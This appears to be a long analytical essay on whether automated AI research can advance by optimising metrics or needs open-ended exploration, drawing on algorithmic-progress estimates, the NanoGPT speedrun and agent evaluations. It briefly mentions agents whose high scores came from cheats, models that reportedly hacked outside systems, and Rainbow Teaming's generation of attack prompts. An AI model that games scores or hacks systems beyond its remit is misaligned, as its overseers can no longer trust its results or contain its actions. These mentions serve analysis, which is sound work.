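In the cases so far, people chose the question and the AI system looked for the answer. Whether that matters for AI research depends partly on how the field has advanced. To test the claim that progress depends on new directions, one can list past advances, estimate how much each contributed, and ask whether people could have reached it by optimising the metrics used at the time.

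The last step is the hardest because it involves judging something that didn't happen. But optimisation can go further in AI than in most fields. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers can train systems directly on the metrics they use to judge them, so performance can rise without a mature theory. In medicine, practical and ethical constraints prevent such direct optimisation.

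### How much each advance contributed

Researchers usually measure an advance by the computing power it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10x. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes produced that gain. They removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. For a few changes they relied on calculations or published estimates. These are their results for the amount of compute that developers typically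 used in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms. For the Transformer, ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86/8.12, or 72%.

The Transformer's share is so large because its advantage grows with scale. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations in training, and L the loss above the floor that no model can beat. Gundlach and colleagues fitted these curves:

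- Transformer: L = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Suppose a Transformer trained with C operations and an LSTM trained with C′ reach the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal makes C′/C proportional to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

These figures are very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the effect of scale might change at larger scales. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves anchored to losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The first two changes in the table still account for most of the gain across that range.

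The result also depends on the period studied. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0x gain in efficiency, and better model recipes gave only 3.7x. Every recipe they used was a Transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest change in Gundlach's table, the move to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could find many such data improvements by trial and error, since they can train a model on each version and compare the scores.

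There is no agreed figure for the overall rate either. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The newsletter's own best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, of three estimates that all imply a halving time of six to eight months, two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

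### Three large advances

#### The Transformer

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation and make training faster. An LSTM has to work through a sentence in order, while a Transformer can process all the words in a training sentence at once, which suits modern chips. The first version beat the best published systems on standard translation tests. A search that kept whatever raised the translation score would therefore have kept the Transformer, so it is not an example of a stepping stone that looked bad at first.

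Such a search might still have had trouble reaching the Transformer. Removing recurrence from a translation network also removes most of its information about word order, so the designers had to add another way to represent position. A loop that tests one edit at a time would probably have undone the first edit before trying the second. The training settings also have to suit the design. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained using SGD, an older optimiser, with a batch size over 128. Another group had already shown that SGD can come close to the usual optimiser with the right settings. Someone who put a Transformer into an old training script could easily have concluded that the idea was bad.

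The Transformer barely qualifies as a new method, the fourth rung of the ladder. Attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks, and the Transformer built the whole network around it. Its translation scores couldn't have shown how valuable it would become. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage over the LSTM at about 77x for the amounts of compute common in 2017, but its later importance came from much larger models trained for other purposes.

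#### Scaling laws and their revision

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI asked how a language model's loss depends on its size, data and compute, so that they could work out how best to use a given compute budget. This belongs on the fifth rung, asking a new question, though Hestness and colleagues had asked it earlier and published measurements of how deep learning scales in 2017. A loop like autoresearch would have reverted most of the runs that such measurements require.

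The first answer, Kaplan's formula, was wrong. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow about equally, each to roughly 3.2 times its previous amount. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his models, the way he counted parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

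Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the correction saves. It gives these values:

| Training operations | Gain from the corrected balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01x |
| 1.3 × 10²² (typical of 2023) | 3.7x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x |

The correction is on the lowest rung because it changes only two settings. A developer could have found it by trying several model sizes at the full budget and keeping the best, but each attempt would have required a full training run. An agent experimenting at 10¹⁹ operations would have seen a gain of 1% and had little reason to pursue it. Plotting the loss across scales made it possible to find the better setting with less compute. The 3.7x estimate depends on developers having followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, outsiders don't know which recipe the developers used.

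#### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, learned partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Developers wanted higher scores in mathematics and programming, and they used the score itself as the training signal.

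Reasoning models are the easiest of the three advances to credit to optimisation. Reinforcement learning and language models were already familiar, so the advance fits the third rung, where an insight about the task shows how to use known parts. But early versions were worse in some ways. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, improved greatly at mathematics, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. Reasoning models also cost much more to run, so a developer trying to reduce the cost of each answer would have moved away from them.

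The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. This is 96% when p = 5% but only 0.6% when p = 0.01%, in which case training rarely has a correct answer to reinforce. A developer who tried the same method on a much weaker language model could have seen no improvement.

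Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute, but they left this gain out of their own total. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

### The record of small gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of small gains. Between May 2024 and March 2026, its contributors, of whom METR counted 36, cut the time to train a 124-million-parameter model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31x. Each of the 77 records improved on the previous one by about 4.6% on average, which compounds to that total. The steps were unequal, and one contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

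METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0x |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x |

The product is 32x, which matches the total apart from rounding. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21x, so the deep ideas and the one breakthrough, the Muon optimiser, contributed only a further factor of about 1.5.

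This favours the view that patient improvement is enough, but most of the speedup came from ideas that people outside the contest had already found. The supply of such ideas also shrinks. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, partly through improvements not published elsewhere. The contest's objective stayed the same, but participants started inventing more once they had used up much of what they could borrow.

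Some gains required no new idea. Station, one of the AI systems that has set a record, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive, Jeff Clune's company, had cut the record by about 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

Karpathy's autoresearch produced even smaller steps. Its 20 improvements made training 11% faster on the larger model, an average of about 0.5% each. For the next round, Karpathy wrote on Hacker News, he told the agent to look for inspiration in the speedrun's code. It came back with a lot of tuning and some architecture changes, a few of which helped, and training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. The larger ideas in that round came at least partly from human work that Karpathy had pointed out to the agent.

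### Agents on the optimiser track

One track of the speedrun lets contestants change only the optimiser and related settings, and counts the training steps needed to reach the target loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on this track for two weeks in spring 2026. The company, which trains models and builds research tools, let the agents use its idle computers for about 10,000 runs. Claude reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, usually just to check on the agents. Both agents relied on new human entries to keep improving.

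For part of the experiment, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline under this rule. The ideas may not all have been bad, because the agents often tested a new optimiser without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect thinks this led them to drop promising directions too early, such as the optimisers Shampoo and SOAP in the first session. Claude's record-setting recipe in the last session used SOAP for part of the network.

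Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) repeated the test with 18 models in 153 runs, without internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600.

| Model | Best result | Share of the gap to the human entry closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 steps | 54% |
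| Kimi K3 | 2,930 steps | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 steps | 36% |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences in this table mean little. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, so the results are best cases.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found the same winning ideas. The better models were better experimenters, repeating borderline tests, returning to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removing components that no longer helped. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. An agent working towards a fixed score had therefore found a way to get past a deceptive problem.

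Prime Intellect doesn't know whether the lack of new methods is due to the models or the task. The high score is also specific to this track. On NanoGPT-Bench, another test based on the speedrun, agents without internet access recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months.

### Hindsight, scale and dependence

A breakthrough can look inevitable in hindsight because everyone now knows which pieces fitted together. Attention and the demand for faster training both existed before 2017, but so did many ideas that did not lead to advances. A breakthrough can also look larger than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so their 352x figure includes whatever researchers had already gained by adding attention to recurrent networks. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs and that better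 settings might narrow the gap. The speedrun's log is incomplete because it lists only the ideas that worked.

The balance between large and small advances also depends on model size. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave a gain of only about 20x, less than the 32x that hardware gains over a decade under Moore's law. The speedrun also uses a small model, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of Gundlach's group, notes that it misses effects that depend on scale. Small experiments therefore tend to make progress look like an accumulation of minor improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. An agent searching with five-minute experiments would always reject such methods.

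A smooth record of progress doesn't rule out a few large jumps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an older survey of fields such as chess and physics simulation, which found that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve. A single invention can produce such a curve as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual model, in which capability is the product of algorithmic quality and compute, because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales.

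Small gains can also depend on an earlier large one. NorMuon, MuonEq and Contra-Muon, three of the methods the Prime Intellect agents used, all modify the update step of Muon, so none could have existed before it. Patel and Han argue that changes to model design mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, for example by keeping long training runs stable. Such a change may save almost no compute in a small test and still contribute to a large gain. If a Transformer of 2023 size would have failed without it, part of the Transformer's 352x gain should be credited to that change.

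Gundlach and colleagues found in their own small-scale tests that gains are not independent. Multiplying the separate gains from the Transformer and the later components they tested predicted a 21.7x improvement over the LSTM, but combining them gave only 7.9x. The Transformer's 72% share is therefore one way of dividing up a joint result. It can't show how far the field would have got with the Transformer alone or with only the small improvements.

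## Judging whether automated AI research needs open-ended exploration

A few large ideas account for most of the measured gains from better algorithms, but a long series of smaller improvements came with them, so the history alone doesn't show whether automated research needs open-ended exploration. People who think it does rely on a more general argument:

1. AI can't keep improving indefinitely without some new directions that current metrics don't reward.
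2. Optimising those metrics doesn't supply such directions.
3. Research agents have no other reliable way to find them.
4. Fully automated AI research will therefore stall.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that people no longer supply the directions themselves.

### The case for the requirement

Hughes and colleagues give the most general defence of the need for open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. By definition, a superhuman AI would do a wide range of tasks better than any person. People keep making discoveries, so a system that couldn't keep making them would not be superhuman.

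Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a model will learn to do this from a fixed collection of human writing. They call open-endedness "fundamentally an experiential process" because a system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced and to what its observer now believes. Written records seldom preserve how people arrived at their ideas. They accept that a suitable dataset could exist, but think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

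In 2024 they expected the gains from scaling up training on such data to "soon plateau". Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts, so the progress since then is a poor test of that prediction. The argument is also about what a superhuman AI must be able to do, not how it gets built, so agents that aren't open-ended might still do enough of the engineering to produce a system that is.

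Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, applies the argument to research agents. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarises a talk in which she said that agents working on open problems improve early and then level off, while human experts on the same problems keep improving as they get more time and computing power. The summary gives no figures for this. It also describes MLGym, a test environment from Raileanu's team, where simple agents raised their scores by tuning settings and swapping architectures but invented no method that an expert would adopt.

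Raileanu argues that developers can search well for anything they can measure, but don't know how to reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" she says. As a stopgap, she suggests having a language model judge what people would find interesting.

Her team has used this kind of search successfully in AI safety. Its Rainbow Teaming system filled a grid of risk categories and attack styles with prompts that make a language model misbehave, and reused what worked in one cell to find attacks for another. Training on these prompts made the model more resistant to such attacks. But it is fairly easy to check whether a prompt has made a model misbehave, so this success is only weak evidence that the method would work for research ideas.

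Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, take a narrower position. They expect agents to make rapid progress on goals that a program can verify, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement. They also warn that some bottlenecks become visible only when they hold up progress. For example, it was not clear how much good training environments matter for reinforcement learning until developers needed them.

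### How far engineering and scale can go

The most direct argument against needing open-ended exploration is that AI research is mostly engineering. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, made a more detailed case in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He asks whether the work is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and decides that it is mostly like building with Lego. He thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may not need to.

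Clark relies largely on engineering tests such as PostTrainBench, in which agents fine-tune small open models to do better on standard benchmarks. The best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. He believes agents may already be able to automate all of AI engineering, but is unsure how much of AI research they can automate. He accepts that uncreative systems would improve themselves more slowly than creative ones. After ten years, nothing more impressive has replaced move 37 as the standard example of AI creativity, which he considers a weak sign against such creativity.

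Anthropic makes the same case for incremental progress in *When AI builds itself*, but Clark co-wrote that essay, so it is not independent support. The essay also suggests that models may eventually acquire the research taste they now lack, just as they learned to explain jokes. Its evidence is that newer models are better at proposing the next step in a research session, which suggests that their short-term judgement is improving. That improvement may not extend to choosing a direction for months of work.

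The engineering reply is stronger for the next few years than for the long term, because engineering may only postpone the need for new directions. Suppose a major idea provides enough follow-up work to keep human researchers busy for five years. Agents that work ten times as fast would finish it in six months, and the field would then need another major idea. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors similarly began to invent more once they had used up many of the ideas they could borrow.

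### What it costs to find ideas by trial and error

Agents might not need insight if a developer can run them enough times. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a good idea looks useless in a single run, but a large developer can run it many thousands of times.

The evaluation by Li and colleagues gives a rough price. They spent about $100,000 on model inference and found three novel solutions, so each cost about $33,000. This is an overestimate, because the money also paid for separate experiments on memory and scaffolds. Their average costs per run allow a better estimate. Each model made 108 runs in the main evaluation, and the totals for five of the seven models are:

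| Model | Average cost per run | Cost of 108 runs | Novel solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | $9,700 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | $33.00 | $3,600 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | $1,800 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $4.30 | $460 | 0 |
| LongCat-2.0 | $3.90 | $420 | 1 |

These runs cost about $15,900. The other two models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code, and Kimi produced the third novel solution. Even if both cost as much as Claude Opus 4.7, the main evaluation would cost about $35,000, or $12,000 per novel solution. LongCat-2.0 produced one for $420, but three successes are far too few to show which model offers the best value.

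These prices leave out the work of writing the tasks and verifiers. More importantly, all three solutions were built from known parts, so the prices don't show what a new method or a new question would cost.

For more original ideas, the available evidence gives only an upper limit on how often they occur. None of the 3,222 scored runs in *Heuresis* produced an idea rated "Original". If each run had an independent probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none would be

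(1 − p)³²²²

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0009, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.09%, or one run in roughly 1,080.

However, the runs were not independent, because later runs in a search can build on earlier ones and agents often repeat similar ideas. If the 3,222 runs were equivalent to only 300 independent ones, the upper limit on the rate of original ideas would rise to about 1%. The result is also consistent with either a very low rate or zero. A large developer could easily afford to keep trying if one run in 2,000 produced an original idea, but extra runs would be wasted if none ever did.

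### Why recognising a good idea can cost more than producing it

Trial and error works only if someone can pick out the successes. In mathematics, a proof checker can do much of this. GPT-6 Astra's fixed-budget attempts at the Erdős conjectures cost roughly $10,000 per solution, close to the $12,000 above. The checker identified the correct proofs automatically.

In this made-up example, no such checker exists. One research idea in 10,000 is original and valuable, and each idea costs $10 to generate. A language-model judge accepts 90% of the valuable ideas and 1% of the rest.

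- Generating 100,000 ideas costs $1 million and produces ten valuable ones.
- The judge accepts nine of these, along with about 1,000 others.
- If each accepted idea needs a $10,000 training run to test it, the tests cost about $10 million.

Recognising the nine good ideas costs ten times as much as generating all 100,000. Testing costs about $1.1 million per good idea found. If one idea in 100 were valuable, this would fall to about $21,000 with the same judge and tests. So the rarer good ideas are, the more the developer spends on rejecting bad ones. The judge in this example is probably better than current ones, whose judgments matched scientists' only weakly in Bao and colleagues' tests.

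A high score doesn't show that an unusual solution is a real novelty, because the score may come from cheating. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, a reviewer looking for solutions that depart from standard techniques would have found about five cheats for every real novelty.

Stepping stones are even harder to recognise. A reader who commented on the Air Street Press summary points out that a promising dead end turns out to be useful only later, when it is combined with something else. The developer therefore has to decide whether to keep it before the evidence that would justify keeping it exists. Archiving the idea takes few resources, but developing it takes computing power, and a developer can't do that for every failure.

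A better judge could lower these costs. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, suggest training a model on many algorithms paired with their results, so that it can predict how well a new algorithm will perform before anyone runs it. They warn that an off-the-shelf judge would probably do poorly, because the best new algorithms would be unlike those in its training data.

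### People could keep setting the directions

Another reply is that the argument assumes, without saying so, that agents must choose research directions, when people can keep doing that while agents do the rest. Anthropic argues that AI research would accelerate even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher could steer far more work.

How much it would accelerate depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people must do a share s of the work at their current pace, and agents do the rest k times as fast, the overall speedup is

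1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of the work left to people | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, which under Amdahl's law would allow a very large speedup if the rest were automated. Kapoor and Narayanan use the same law to argue that speeding up some parts a hundredfold could make little difference overall if many bottlenecks remain. They disagree mainly about the size of s, the share of the work that automation doesn't speed up.

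That share should measure how long projects wait for people, which may be much longer than the time people spend choosing directions. A researcher might pick a project in an afternoon but need months of reading and failed experiments beforehand to choose well. The share could also grow as agents get faster, because people would have more results to judge. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. So for now the company seems to need help choosing among ideas more than it needs more ideas.

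If people remain involved, the argument no longer shows that AI progress will stall. It still shows that a fully automated system would.

### Training agents to explore

Even if agents lack the means to explore now, they may acquire them through training. One approach that Hughes and colleagues suggest is continually adjusting the difficulty of an agent's tasks to its ability, so that the tasks stay challenging but learnable. This requires a large supply of varied tasks, which Goldie and colleagues built a system called DiscoGen to generate for machine-learning research.

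DiscoGen selects a field, such as language modelling or image classification, and sets which parts of the algorithm the agent may change. The agent develops its algorithm on one group of datasets, and DiscoGen then tests it on datasets the agent has not seen. In an outer loop, a developer can use the hidden test scores to improve the agent itself. DiscoBench is a fixed set of these tasks for comparing agents.

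For most fields, this formula gives the number of possible tasks:

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

Here m is the number of parts the agent might change, d is the number of datasets, and b is the number of alternative versions of the code. The 2 and 3 stand for the two kinds of starting code and the three measures of success. Language modelling has m = 3, d = 4 and b = 2, so it offers 6 × 2 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks.

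The 14 fields together allow about 99 billion combinations, but about 98% of these come from one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The median field has about 60,000. People chose every field, component and dataset, so the tasks, like POET's obstacle courses, vary widely within limits that the system can't change.

To test whether task variety helps, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the instructions of a research agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 over 30 rounds, using between one and 30 different tasks. They then rated the agent on DiscoBench using Elo scores, where a larger lead means a higher chance of winning a direct comparison.

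| Tasks used for tuning | Rating in familiar fields | Rating in new fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

These ratings are for performance on the hidden datasets. The ratings in both columns rise with the number of tasks, but the improvement in new fields is small. A lead of 41 points corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals for one task (954–1,011) and 30 tasks (995–1,052) overlap.

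The experiment changed the agent's instructions but not the model's weights, so it doesn't show what training on millions of tasks would do. The reward was still measured performance. Training at that scale with the same reward might teach an agent when to abandon an approach or how to find methods that work on unfamiliar data, but it would give the agent no direct reason to pose a new question or keep a failed attempt that looks promising.

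None of the three open models tested had a higher overall rating than the standard algorithms. In another comparison, DeepSeek V3.2 produced valid solutions in 92.4% of attempts when it started from working code, but many of these solutions stayed close to the original. Starting from empty functions left more room for new designs but lowered the share of valid solutions to 75.4%.

### What forecasts and company measures count

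Forecasts differ in how much they depend on research taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models research taste separately from coding, so it doesn't assume that an agent that can write all the code can also choose the experiments.

Clark thinks there is about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model can train its own successor without human help, and about a 30% chance for 2027. He expects it to take longer than 2027 because he thinks AI research requires some creativity and unorthodox insight, which models have not yet shown in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

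Neither outcome would be very conclusive. A model could train one successor by applying known methods at a larger scale, without finding a new direction, but the requirement concerns whether a long series of successors could keep improving. The forecast could also fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a deliberate slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked outside systems, and that several company leaders have called for slower development.

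Companies' own measures mostly track how much work people delegate to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI collaborates under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

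Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. A person still supplies the prompt at AL4, so the 26% figure can't show whether Claude could choose its own directions. Anthropic reports no work at AL5, where a system would have to identify a problem, decide what work it requires, and then develop, test and deploy the solution.

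OpenAI's "research intern" target has a similar limit, because it covers clearly specified research under human direction. Either company could fully meet its measure without showing that its agents explore. Delegating a large share of the work also doesn't imply an equally large increase in speed, since the remaining work may determine how long a project takes.

### Three cases and their speeds

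The requirement matters for forecasts because each way of resolving it implies a different pace of progress.

| Case | Effect on the pace of AI research | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doesn't need open-ended exploration | Agents can take over the whole loop and keep accelerating it | Computing power and the time experiments take |
| Progress needs it, and people supply it | Research speeds up, but only as far as Amdahl's law allows | How quickly people can choose directions and judge results |
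| Progress needs it, and nobody supplies enough | Research speeds up at first, then slows as known directions run out | The supply of new ideas |

The first case, in which progress doesn't need human-like ingenuity, would produce the fastest change. Agents could then reach much the same pace as in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, which assumes that AI systems develop that ingenuity.

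Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards the second case, in which people continue to set directions and AI development becomes steadily more efficient. It expects each person to get much more done, so that a company of 100 people might eventually do the work of 10,000 or more. A developer in this position would have to decide whether to keep people in the loop. Removing them would eliminate the human bottleneck, but it could also cut off the supply of new directions and lead to the third case.

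The third case resembles the slowest of Anthropic's scenarios, in which research judgement doesn't improve with more data and computing power, and progress stalls until there is a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. The company considers this unlikely because the capabilities it can measure have kept improving. However, agents that had stopped finding new directions could keep raising scores on those capabilities while known directions still had room for improvement.
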